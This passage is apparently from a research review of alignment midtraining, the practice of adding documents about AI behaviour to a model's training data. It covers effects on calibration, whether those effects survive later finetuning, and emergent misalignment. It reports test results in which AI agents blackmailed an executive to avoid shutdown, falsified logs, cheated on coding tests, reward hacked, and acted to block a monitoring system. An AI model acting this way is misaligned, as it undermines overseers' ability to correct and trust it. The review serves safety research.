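In the small models, educational filtering raised accuracy but apparently ruined calibration. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have adopted the filter. Both effects reversed in the larger models, and Fan and colleagues warn against choosing data based only on small trial models. But the reversal in calibration was slight, since the larger models had a weak negative correlation whichever source they were trained on.

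The correlation between accuracy and average confidence across benchmarks is a poor measure of calibration. Suppose a model scores 40%, 50%, 60% and 70% on four benchmarks, with an average confidence of 70%, 80%, 90% and 100%. The correlation is 1, but the model is 30 points overconfident on every benchmark. A low correlation suggests a problem, since a model calibrated on each benchmark would have an average confidence equal to its accuracy, but it doesn't show how large the problem is. If the four accuracies are close together, errors of a point or two can reverse the correlation's sign.

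There were only four language-inference benchmarks, and one has just 56 questions. With four data points, a single correlation has to exceed about 0.95 to be statistically significant by the usual test. The results for code also look like noise, since the correlation in the larger models was −0.32 with 25% code, −0.64 with 35% and +0.26 with 45%.

The RefinedWeb and FineWeb-Edu mixtures also used different collections of code, so the comparison isn't perfectly matched. That probably doesn't explain the result for small models, because DCLM, the third web source, was paired with the same code as FineWeb-Edu and had a correlation of 0.54.

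On science benchmarks, the filter raised accuracy by 2.1 points in the small models and 2.5 in the large ones, and the correlation stayed between 0.68 and 0.83 for every web source. So if educational filtering harms calibration, it probably does so only on some kinds of task. Fan and colleagues had the confidence data to calculate the expected calibration error for each benchmark, which would have been much easier to interpret.

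*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) measured calibration error in models pretrained with and without a description of each document's source or type before its text. These descriptions are similar to the good and bad labels in conditional training. The models learned artificial languages generated by fixed rules. Calibration error fell during training in both cases, with no significant difference between them. This is reassuring about labels, but the experiment did not change the documents themselves.

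### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala proved that a well-calibrated base model has to make up facts at a certain rate, even if everything in its training data is true. The result applies to arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that no rule can predict.

Suppose a model trains on 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them concern someone whose birthday appears only once. A statistical method developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good uses the share of one-off items to estimate how much is still unseen. By this estimate, about 20% of further birthday statements from the same source would concern people absent from the data. A calibrated model therefore has to assign about 20% of its probability to birthdays absent from the data. Because it can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, nearly all of that 20%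 goes to falsehoods.

In its simplest form, the bound holds with a probability of at least 99% over the choice of training data:

$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; \widehat{MF} \;-\; \text{miscalibration} \;-\; \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible hallucinations}|} \;-\; \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

$\widehat{MF}$ is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by the number of training documents $n$. Miscalibration measures the gap between the probability the model gives to groups of statements and how often those statements really occur. The last two terms are usually tiny, so if $\widehat{MF}$ is 20% and miscalibration is 5 percentage points, the floor is about 15%.

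To simplify, the proof assumes that each document contains at most one fact, that the model writes without a prompt, and that unseen statements are on average equally likely to be true. Kalai and colleagues later extended the result to prompted questions and to models that can answer "I don't know". They stress that the result doesn't make hallucination inevitable. A program that looked up answers in a database and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but it would model ordinary text very poorly.

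The bound gives developers a reason to care how often facts are repeated. Titles of published papers appear in many places, so there is no statistical reason for a model to invent them. Removing duplicates probably raises the share of facts that appear only once. Synthetic documents may do the same if each one has its own invented laboratory, researchers and dates. The bound doesn't apply directly to those documents, because it assumes the training data is true. But a model could still plausibly learn from them that text about AI is full of names it has never seen before.

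### Repeating some facts on purpose

If miscalibration lowers the minimum hallucination rate, a developer might reduce hallucination by deliberately making a model overconfident about some facts. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) tested this by repeating part of the training data. The first tests used very simple models that predict each item in a film record from the item before it. As the share of records that appeared only once rose from 0 to 100%, hallucination rose from about 0 to 50%. Counting about 6% of the records twice increased miscalibration and in some cases halved hallucination.

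They then finetuned four older language models on invented biographies, each with a name, birth date, home town, college, subject, job and employer. In one run with T5-Small, they trained normally for two-thirds of the time, then repeated 5% of the biographies ten times. Hallucination fell by about 40%, while miscalibration rose and stayed high. Accuracy on direct questions stayed roughly where it was before the repetition, whereas it kept improving slowly when they trained without repetition.

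The best time to repeat the examples depended on the type of model. The two T5 models, which read the whole input before writing, benefited only from late repetition. In two GPT-2 models, which predict one token after another like most chat models, early repetition reduced hallucination by 8 to 10%, while late repetition increased it. Repeating the examples both early and late made little difference to any of the models.

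The GPT-2 results are more relevant to upsampling, but they don't support a general rule that repetition makes models more truthful. The experiments also used finetuning on short biographies, which is very different from pretraining on the web. Still, they show that repeating a small share of the data can change a model's confidence without changing its accuracy much. Miao and Kearns warn that a model may also start to bring up the repeated facts unprompted. Similarly, a model trained on repeated material about honest AIs might bring them up too readily, including when someone asks what an ordinary AI would do.

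### What post-training does to confidence

Finished assistants are often badly calibrated, but the most likely cause is post-training rather than data curation. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and post-trained versions of six open models on MMLU, an exam benchmark. The post-trained versions were tested with and without the chat format, which marks who is speaking. The table shows expected calibration error in percentage points.

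| Model | Base | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 |

On average, post-training added 13.1 points of error, and the chat format raised the total increase to 15.8. Accuracy improved by 3.7 points without the chat format and slightly more with it, so an accuracy benchmark would have shown only the improvement. The models were also more confident in an answer when the prompt presented it as their own instead of the user's. The difference averaged between 16 and 27 points, depending on how the researchers asked the models for their confidence.

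A model's calibration depends on the method of post-training. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, tested Llama 3.1 8B on medical exam questions after successive stages of post-training. Its calibration error was 14.9 points after supervised finetuning, 25.1 after preference training, and 25.2 after reinforcement learning. Nakkiran and colleagues found a similar pattern in models based on Mistral 7B, where the base and supervised versions were better calibrated than the preference-trained version.

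This fits the theory, since supervised finetuning uses the same loss as pretraining, while preference training and reinforcement learning reward something else. However, *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) reports that instruction tuning, a form of supervised finetuning, made open models overconfident whichever dataset their developers had used. Kalai and colleagues also blame how most benchmarks are scored. A wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, so a model that developers tune for high scores should always guess.

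Developers can repair some of this damage. Luo and colleagues divide the post-trained model's raw scores by a single number, which makes its probabilities less extreme. They choose the number so that the model's confidence matches the base model's on questions where the two give the same answer. This reduced the calibration error of a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on MMLU from 23.7 to 8.6 points. But the method relies on the base model being well calibrated. If added documents had skewed the base model's expectations about AI, matching its confidence on that subject could carry the skew into the assistant.

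Because post-training has such a large effect, a developer who finds that an alignment-upsampled assistant is overconfident can't conclude that the upsampled documents caused the overconfidence. The matched control has to go through the same post-training, and the developer should test both models before and after. Testing only the base models would not be enough, because differences from pretraining may not survive finetuning. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, the correlation between a mixture's average confidence before and after finetuning was 0.66 for the small models and 0.41 for the larger ones, so some differences survived, but less reliably in the larger models.

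### Two tests that nobody seems to have run

No published study appears to have measured the calibration of a model trained with alignment upsampling. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reviews a growing number of similar experiments, but the findings it describes are about beliefs, motivations and behaviour.

One test should use general questions. Researchers could calculate expected calibration error and Brier scores for the models Tice and colleagues released, using the exam questions, and apply Nakkiran and colleagues' repeated sampling to open questions. Any change will probably be small because the added text is such a small part of the corpus. The versions that got aligned documents late are the most interesting, because their MMLU scores were six points below the baseline's. If their confidence fell by the same amount, their calibration may be fine; otherwise, they have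 become overconfident as well as less accurate. Researchers would need repeat runs to rule out chance.

The other test should use forecasts of how AI systems behave, because the arithmetic implies a large change there. Researchers could collect safety tests that counted how often an AI lied, hid a mistake or resisted shutdown, using only results published after the models' training data ended. The collection should include tests where misconduct was common and others where it was rare. Each model would then read a description of a test and give the probability that the AI in it behaved well. Models of this size may be bad at stating percentages, so it would be safer to offer two outcomes and measure the probability the model assigns to each.

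Tice and colleagues' twin models would be good to compare. If the content of the documents matters, the model with aligned documents should predict too much good conduct, or at least more than its twin with misaligned documents. If the baseline is too pessimistic, though, the aligned documents might improve its forecasts. The filtered model should be tested too, because it saw very little text about how AIs behave in high-stakes situations.

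Asking a model to predict its own behaviour would not show whether it trusts other AI systems too much. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) compares models' predictions of their own altruism with their actual behaviour, and proposes treating a gap of up to 5 percentage points as good calibration. The gap was 33 points for Grok 4 Fast and 5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A model trained on documents that show aligned AI might do well on this measure, because it expects to behave well and does, and still trust other AI systems far too much. A few matching questions about people, such as whether an accountant reported an error, would show whether the optimism had spread beyond AI.

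## Whether the added disposition survives later training

A developer has little reason to accept side effects if the benefit disappears before anyone uses the model. In the original experiment, Tice and colleagues found that much of the effect on two-choice questions survived supervised finetuning and preference training, but they used a fairly small model and no reinforcement learning. Other teams have since tried larger models, longer post-training and more realistic tests. Some found a large lasting benefit, and others found almost none.

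### Adding documents before reasoning training

OpenAI ran the closest follow-up in March 2026. Its researchers made three versions of a pretrained model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. They trained the first on 230,000 of the original experiment's documents about well-behaved AIs (about 340 million tokens) and the second on the same number of documents about badly behaved AIs. They trained the third on neither set.

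All three models then went through supervised finetuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions. OpenAI left out safety training because it could have masked or amplified the effect of the documents. The finished models did about equally well on hard science questions and competitive programming, so the documents didn't noticeably reduce capability.

On the original two-choice questions, the models ranked as expected, with the aligned-document model best and the misaligned-document model worst. The differences were smaller than in the original experiment, and smaller still on the Textbook questions, which are less like the documents.

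The models did not rank in this order in conversation. OpenAI used seven chat tests, including one built from real ChatGPT conversations that tend to provoke deception. The two document-trained models scored about the same on five of them. The aligned-document model did better on a test of whether an AI facing replacement would blackmail someone. The misaligned-document model did better on a benchmark about difficult trade-offs in human well-being. Both scored at least as well as the baseline on every test.

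OpenAI also tested the models on agentic tasks. In some, a model could secretly break rules, and others were coding problems that it could pass only by cheating. The three models' average results on these tests did not differ significantly, though their ranking varied by test. For example, the aligned-document model was the best at not falsifying logs but the worst on a test about checking long documents.

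OpenAI has no good explanation for why documents about bad AIs sometimes gave better scores than documents about good ones. It hypothesizes that both kinds make alignment failures more salient to the model, which then learns good behaviour from fewer examples during reinforcement learning. This fits the earlier finding that a model trained on some toxic text can be easier to make polite. However, the baseline had no extra text, so the experiment can't show that the subject of the documents mattered. A fourth model trained on synthetic documents about something else would have helped test this.

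The documents may also have taught the models to recognise tests. Many of the documents put an AI in contrived dilemmas like those safety researchers use, and one sample is a news feature about a controlled study of an AI monitor. OpenAI cautions that such training could make a model more aware of being evaluated instead of more aligned, and that greater salience could make the model harder to monitor, but it measured neither effect.

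### When finetuning points the other way

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (September 2026) examines how the effect of added documents depends on later finetuning. The team invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. One set of documents describes clerks who follow a Charter with seven rules for choosing a crew. A crew must have enough skill, any required specialty, and fewer than three runs that week. Among the crews that qualify, the clerk picks the one with the fewest runs that year, and three more rules break ties. The Charter never mentions price. Another set describes clerks who always choose the cheapest crew. Control models were trained on the same amount of unrelated text.

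After general instruction training, the team finetuned each model on 8,192 example assignments. In the ambiguous examples, the Charter's choice was also the cheapest. In one, a voyage of difficulty 4 needs three sailors for five days. Kest is the only crew with enough skill, and its quote of 405 coins is also the lowest, with the next at 510. The model can learn how to do the task from the answer "Kest", but not which motive to follow.

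The team then tested the models on voyages where the two motives lead to different choices of crew. The table shows how often GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, chose the Charter's crew after 190 million tokens of midtraining.

| Finetuning examples | Charter documents | Unrelated text | Profit documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ambiguous | 90% | 37% | 5% |
| 2% favour profit | 13% | 5% | 0% |
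| 2% favour the Charter | 92% | 77% | 38% |
| All favour the Charter | 98% | 98% | 92% |

When the examples were all ambiguous, the documents largely determined the model's motive. When 164 of the 8,192 examples favoured profit, Charter-following fell from 90% to 13%, and the model's lead over the control fell from 53 points to 8. Training on a billion tokens instead of 190 million raised Charter-following only from 13% to 17%.

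Those 164 examples made up only 2% of the data, but they were the only ones that distinguished the motives, so it isn't surprising that a model learned from them. The team also tried a mix in which 10% of the examples favoured each motive and the rest were ambiguous. Because this finetuning evidence was balanced, the documents should have decided which motive the model learned, but the mix removed most of their effect. This result is stronger evidence that the documents' influence is fragile.

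The profit documents had a more lasting effect. After finetuning with 164 examples that favoured the Charter, the model trained on those documents still chose the cheapest crew slightly more often than the Charter's (46% to 38%). The team found no comparable resistance to conflicting examples across the other models and doses.

The conflicting examples barely changed the Charter-trained model's answers in chat tests, even though one version followed the Charter 90% of the time and the other 13%. Both versions were equally accurate about the rules, recited them when asked how they would pick a crew, and were about equally likely to favour rules over profit in general questions, so a developer who only chatted with them would have had no reason to prefer either one.

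They were also about equally likely to bring the Charter's rules into unrelated questions, such as how to choose between two equally qualified nurses. This suggests that a model can lose the behaviour the documents were meant to teach and still mention their content where it doesn't belong.

The team also looked for wider side effects in models finetuned only on ambiguous examples. These models scored almost the same on exams as the original GLM-4.5-Air, but the midtrained ones refused harmless requests somewhat more often than the original did. The models trained on Charter or profit documents also became slightly worse at following instructions.

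### Rules that finetuning does not demonstrate

Developers hope that documents will cover situations that post-training leaves out. To test this, the team finetuned models only on examples that favoured the Charter, but in which two of its seven rules never affected the answer. These were the limit on runs per week and a tie-breaker based on how often a crew had recently been deferred.

The control models followed the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly, so the documents added nothing there. On the two undemonstrated rules, GLM-4.5-Air complied 53% of the time with the Charter documents and 19% with unrelated text. The documents made less difference in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model (37% against 26%). Both gains are real, but neither model followed the undemonstrated rules reliably.

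Part of the gain came from worked examples in the documents. In a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model with ambiguous finetuning, the usual documents raised Charter choices from 22% to 65%, while documents that discussed the rules only in general terms raised them to 37%. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to state a principle and have the model work out how to act, since developers often can't demonstrate the situations that worry them most.

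Finetuning can also weaken what a model has learned from documents, even when the finetuning data doesn't contradict them. The team wrote documents about "Python 4", a fictional programming language with eight unusual rules, then finetuned models on 1,024 examples, most of them code that used only four of the rules. In tests of the other four, GLM-4.5-Air's use of the required rule fell from 75% to 50%, and a 12-billion-parameter model's fell from 48% to 9%. The models presumably learned from the examples that code normally doesn't use those four rules.

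The team also replaced supervised finetuning with reinforcement learning on ambiguous voyages. This required a model that could already reason, so the team calculated how training on the documents had changed a base model's parameters and added those changes to the finished public version. After reinforcement learning, when the models answered without reasoning first, both the Charter-trained version and the control usually chose the cheaper crew, and the Charter-trained version was only 8 points ahead. The gap after supervised finetuning was much larger.

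When the model reasoned before choosing, the documents gave it a moderate advantage, which shrank slightly during reinforcement learning. The model sometimes quoted the Charter word for word in its reasoning and then picked the cheapest crew, so it could still recall the documents even when they no longer determined its choice.

These experiments mostly used one training run per condition and a simple invented task. The finetuning was about exactly the task in the test, which gave it an advantage over the documents. Ordinary post-training might not have that advantage. An important strength of the invented setting is that the models had no earlier beliefs about the Charter, so the documents did not have to overcome anything from pretraining.

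### Anthropic's constitution documents

The strongest evidence of a lasting benefit comes from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained base models on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, then finetuned them on a small, general set of conversations. In one test, an AI agent learns that its company is about to shut it down and finds emails showing that the executive in charge is having an affair. With a large set of documents and stories, the rate at which the agent blackmailed the executive fell from 65% to 19%.

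Adding about 12,000 stories (30 million tokens) to the constitution documents cut blackmail and similar misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations with users, so this result is more encouraging than a low score on questions the documents were written from would be. The stories narrated the character's reasons and state of mind as well as its actions. Kutasov and colleagues aren't sure whether that was necessary or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked.

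To test whether the effect would last, researchers prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model. One received only general finetuning, and another was trained on constitution documents before the same finetuning. The other two were trained on the documents and then on higher-quality conversations, which were about avoiding harm for one version and about the model's values for the other. All four then underwent reinforcement learning in settings designed to teach harmlessness. According to a shorter account, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, the versions that were more aligned at the start remained more aligned than the others throughout.

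Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has a perfect score on the blackmail test, but this can't be attributed to the documents alone. Anthropic changed several parts of its training over that period, and it trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 directly on scenarios similar to the test. The controlled comparisons are more informative, but the basic one has the same weakness as OpenAI's: its baseline model skipped the document stage instead of training on unrelated documents.

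Kutasov and colleagues also got a large improvement without training on documents. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. The average rate of misconduct on three tests fell from 22% to about 1%, even though the assistant never faced the dilemma itself in the training conversations. A developer worried about side effects of changing the pretraining data might reasonably try such conversations first.

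However, they report that the improvements from the two methods add up, and they don't regard the methods as substitutes. Models learned facts about the constitution better from documents than from the same material rewritten as questions and answers. They suggest this is because a model learns facts mainly from documents during pretraining, and so learns to treat documents as information about the world.

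After training on the documents, the model still distinguished to some extent between itself and the character they described. It gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what it believes itself, and this gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if reinforcement learning rewarded it.

### Model Spec midtraining

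In Model Spec midtraining, Li, Wichers and colleagues train a model on documents about its intended behaviour (its spec) before alignment finetuning. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* re-tested the models from that work on blackmail and similar misconduct.

| Model | Original | Alignment finetuning only | Documents, then the same finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 67% | 48% | 3% |
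| Qwen3 32B | 51% | 14% | 11% |

These rates are close to those Li, Wichers and colleagues reported. The documents greatly reduced one model's misconduct but had little further effect on the other's, because finetuning alone had already removed most of it.

Conflicting examples weakened this effect too, but less abruptly than in the trading world. When the stress-testing team retrained Qwen2.5 with 2% of the finetuning answers reversed, its misconduct rose from 6% to 31%, compared with 65% without the documents. The document-trained model returned to the original model's level when 20% of the answers were reversed, while Qwen3 reached that level at 80%. One likely reason for the slower decline is that the other finetuning examples supported the spec, whereas in the trading world they were neutral.

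A second experiment tested whether documents change the lesson a model takes from finetuning, or simply affect its views directly. One set of documents linked liking cream cheese to affordability, and another linked it to America. The team finetuned some models to favour cream cheese, then measured how strongly each model favoured affordability or America in general. If $T$ is that measurement, the effect of combining documents $D$ with the cream-cheese finetuning $F$ is

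$$\bigl[T(D,F)-T(\text{no }D,F)\bigr]-\bigl[T(D,\text{no }F)-T(\text{no }D,\text{no }F)\bigr].$$

This subtracts the effect the documents have without the cream-cheese finetuning. A positive result means the documents changed what the model learned from being trained to like cream cheese. Across six models and two values, six of the twelve results were clearly positive, one was marginal, and five were indistinguishable from zero. The mechanism seems to be real but inconsistent in these models, and some of the apparent effect on later learning comes from the documents influencing the model directly.

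Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (June 2026) adapts the method to Gemini 3 Flash. Training on documents describing Gemini's good traits improved results on most of the safety tests and often added to the benefit of finetuning on example conversations. Early versions of the model could list the desired traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation. The researchers spent many weeks without positive results and often saw severe losses of capability, although their final models' capability scores were mostly unchanged.

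### Compassion for animals

In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) studied concern for animals, a value that ordinary safety training rarely covers. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 2,500 synthetic documents that associate AI assistants with this concern. They trained a comparison model on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. Another language model then graded both models' answers to 26 questions about animal welfare.

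| Later general finetuning | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 examples | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 examples | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents' large advantage shrank to 6 points after 2,500 unrelated training examples, and the difference was not significant after 5,000. Commercial post-training is far longer, but a company would probably also use many more documents.

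The comparison is weak evidence on whether documents are a better format than conversations. The document model trained on 5.12 million relevant tokens and the question-and-answer model on 0.19 million, because the documents were much longer and the question-and-answer training counted only the answers. This difference could account for most of the initial gap. It matters less for the finding that the advantage faded, since both models had the same later finetuning.

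A better-matched test compared training on documents about animals with training on documents about urban density. The model trained on the animal documents scored 55.7% on the welfare questions, against 44.8% for the control. It also showed more compassion towards humans, whom the documents never mentioned, and this welcome side effect remained after general finetuning. Brazilek and Tidmarsh found no significant change in power-seeking, acceptance of human correction, resistance to jailbreaks, or scores on a test of common sense.

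They suggest that their effect faded because they added documents to a model that had already been post-trained, whereas Tice and colleagues started from base models. That may be part of the reason, but in another of their experiments, which started from a base model, general supervised finetuning also greatly reduced the compassion scores. Reinforcement learning for general helpfulness did not, which suggests that the type of later training also matters.

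### What could reconcile the results

Whether the added disposition survives probably depends most on whether post-training agrees with it. Anthropic followed its documents with reinforcement learning that taught harmlessness, while OpenAI's later training covered only mathematics, coding and reasoning. In the trading world, finetuning that favoured profit nearly erased the Charter's influence. Tice and colleagues also blamed a mismatch between documents and safety training for the increase in misaligned choices during their post-training.

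Kutasov and colleagues think that a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining when its safety training doesn't cover a situation, which would explain why documents help most in those situations. OpenAI's results offer some support. Scores on six of its seven chat tests improved during reinforcement learning, which left less room for the documents to help. The exception, blackmail, was also the only chat test on which the aligned documents clearly led to better scores than the misaligned ones. The two companies' findings therefore conflict less than their overall conclusions do.

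The type of document matters too. Anthropic's constitution documents describe a named character in depth, and later training teaches the model to be that character. The documents OpenAI used describe many unconnected AIs, so a model may treat them as facts about fictional machines rather than about itself. No one seems to have compared the two sets in the same model with the same post-training.

Documents may also be better at creating new associations than at breaking old ones. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) found this with documents about reward hacking. Getting a model to stop expecting AIs to resist shutdown may therefore be harder than getting it to follow an invented Charter.

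More midtraining data helps up to a point. With ambiguous finetuning, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model chose the Charter's crew 18% of the time after 1 million tokens of midtraining and 65% after 50 million. But GLM-4.5-Air did no better with a billion tokens than with 190 million, and a 4-billion-parameter model showed no effect at any amount the team tried. Too little data is unlikely to explain OpenAI's weak results, since OpenAI used 340 million tokens and Anthropic saw a significant reduction in misconduct with only 14 million tokens of stories.

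The best time to add the documents is less clear. Google DeepMind thinks it helped to start from a pretrained model, because adding documents after post-training can damage the model's chat skills. OpenAI suggests that adding them earlier, during pretraining, might make the effects last better through reinforcement learning. In the original experiment, though, adding them only in midtraining gave most of the benefit on the two-choice questions.

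Even with all of this held constant, a result may not carry over to another model. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, used documents to teach models that unsafe behaviour belongs only in a specially marked context. They then finetuned the models on harmful advice inside that context and tested them outside it. In a model with 120 billion parameters, average misalignment on questions unlike the finetuning data was 17% with the documents and 41% without them. The benefit did not reliably appear in models from the same family with 30 billion or 550 billion parameters, so a developer could not have relied on a successful trial on a small model to predict the result on a larger one.

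## When added documents teach something other than their message

Training text can have lasting effects on a model that the text's writer never intended. The clearest examples come from finetuning, where a person can read the whole dataset and still fail to predict the effect. Synthetic documents can also have unintended effects, even when the model appears to have learned their content exactly.

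### Insecure code and outdated bird names

Researchers discovered emergent misalignment by accident when they finetuned models to answer simple programming requests with insecure code, without mentioning the security holes. When asked about other subjects, the models expressed desires to harm people or take over the world. The examples don't have to be harmful. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) use a dataset in which the assistant only professes unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on it can also make a model broadly misaligned.

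In a related experiment, researchers trained a model to use outdated names for birds. The model then answered other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, and said that the United States had 38 states. The bird names contain nothing about American history, so checking them for historical errors would not have revealed the problem.

### How the persona-selection account explains both

Marks and colleagues explain both results by asking what sort of character would give the answers in the training data. Someone who slips security holes into code is more likely than most people to be malicious, and someone who uses old bird names is more likely to be writing in the nineteenth century. Training on such answers makes the assistant more like that character in other ways.

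Bayes' rule expresses the same idea. If $D$ is the training data, then

$$\frac{P(\text{malicious}\mid D)}{P(\text{honest}\mid D)} = \frac{P(D\mid\text{malicious})}{P(D\mid\text{honest})}\cdot\frac{P(\text{malicious})}{P(\text{honest})}.$$

Suppose the odds are 49 to 1 that an assistant is honest, and a malicious assistant would be 50 times as likely as an honest one to write a given piece of insecure code. After one such example, the odds are about even. After a second, the assistant is about 50 times as likely to be malicious as honest. Real training doesn't carry out this calculation and needs many more examples, but on this account it moves the model in the same direction.

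The rule also shows why inoculation prompting can work. In this technique, the developer keeps the insecure code in the training data but changes the user's message to ask for it. An honest assistant would now write insecure code too, so the first ratio on the right is close to 1 and the odds barely change. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play.

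Plain statements can also change a model's behaviour. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German". When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although the training data contained no examples of it doing so. Alignment upsampling should work in the same way, so an incidental detail in a document could also affect behaviour.

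On this account, some well-meant examples are likely to backfire. Suppose a developer wants an assistant to keep its instructions confidential, and trains it to say that it doesn't know what they are. That answer is a lie, so Marks and colleagues expect the training to make the assistant more willing to lie in general. They would instead train it to say that it can't share its instructions. A story about an admirable AI could have the same flaw if the AI tells a convenient lie.

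### Evidence from inside the models

The best evidence for the persona account comes from tools that break a model's internal activity into features, each active on a particular kind of text. In emergently misaligned versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, one of the features that became more active also responds to quotes from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. Strengthening this feature increased the misbehaviour, and weakening it reduced the misbehaviour.

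Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. By strengthening individual features, they produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models. They could also steer misaligned models almost back to normal. When they linked the features to a million web documents from an open pretraining corpus, they found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. This suggests that finetuning draws on characters the model learned in pretraining.

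Harmful finetuning also weakens some features. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that reactivating some of them can re-align the model. Adding documents about good AIs might therefore help by strengthening these features, but Tice and colleagues' aligned documents gave no protection against emergent misalignment.

### Rival explanations

Some researchers think training produces broad misalignment more easily than a narrow habit, such as writing insecure code but otherwise behaving well. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats this view as compatible with the persona account, since training could easily make a model broadly misaligned if it already represents bad characters.

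In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) distinguish a shift towards a harmful character from damage to the model's ability to keep characters apart. To separate the two, they propose finetuning a model on harmful data while training it to prevent changes in how it answers questionnaires when playing other characters. If the assistant still became harmful, the shift could happen without the damage.

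Li, Dai and colleagues make the most direct challenge to the persona account. They argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation, in which a model misbehaves most on prompts that resemble its training data. They measured this resemblance before the harmful finetuning, using

$$d(x) = 1 - \cos\bigl(h(x),\,\mu\bigr),$$

where $h(x)$ is the original model's internal activity on prompt $x$, and $\mu$ is its average activity on the harmful dataset's prompts. They then finetuned the models and scored their answers to 822 real chat prompts.

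Prompts closer to the training data got more harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, while the original models showed almost no such pattern. This correlation probably overstates the relationship for single prompts, because the researchers averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the result from each model's best layer.

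The form of the data also mattered. When Li, Dai and colleagues trained models on the same content written as advice or as code, the code version produced about half as much misalignment on average. They also tested whether models trained on different data become misaligned in the same way internally. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing a misalignment direction found in that same model cut misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing one found in a model trained on insecure code raised them from 4.5% to 15.3%. A developer therefore can't rely on one internal "evil" signal to detect every case.

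Li, Dai and colleagues also compared the finetuned models with four models that were only prompted to act evil. The prompted models had an average correlation of only −0.08, which the researchers take as evidence that finetuning does not create a general evil persona. However, the individual correlations ranged from −0.66 to +0.69, and two of the prompted models had strong trends in opposite directions.

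These results show that the effect depends heavily on the data, but they don't rule out persona selection, since a character might appear more strongly in situations like those in its training. Distance predicts which questions will get harmful answers, but it doesn't explain why training on insecure code leads to talk of taking over the world rather than to careless answers.

The persona account also has gaps. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that it doesn't predict how coherent the new character will be, or whether that character explains all of the model's behaviour. The account can also be hard to refute, because if it allows for failed portrayals of a character, it can accommodate almost any behaviour. For example, when asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that it did, answered that it didn't, then corrected itself.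 Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was trying to portray a consistent character and failing.

Better tests need more examples of surprising side effects. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) provides many in its 6,575 datasets.

### Documents that made cheating acceptable

Models that learn to reward hack during reinforcement learning can become broadly misaligned. Developers can prevent this with inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that exploiting the tests is acceptable. But they have to control the training prompts, and telling a model that cheating is fine can make it cheat sooner. In *Shallow Beliefs* (September 2026), Jose and Stastny tested whether synthetic documents could give the model the same message beforehand.

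They generated about 56,000 documents, or 200 million tokens, presenting reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses in their tests. They trained Llama 3.3 70B, an already post-trained model, on an equal mix of these documents and ordinary pretraining text. Then they gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests. The environment had loopholes that let a program pass without solving the problem, and the prompt included hints about them.

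Before reinforcement learning, the documents seemed to have worked. The model described reward hacking more favourably than the original model did and applied the idea to related tasks. It kept to this view under hostile prompts and in debates. It was also more approving of the kind of cheating answers it later learned to give.

Jose and Stastny measured misalignment by averaging ten scores. Eight came from an automated auditor that tried 101 scenarios on each model. The other two came from tests in which an AI could use blackmail to stop its developers from installing a monitoring system, or frame a colleague to expand its own role.

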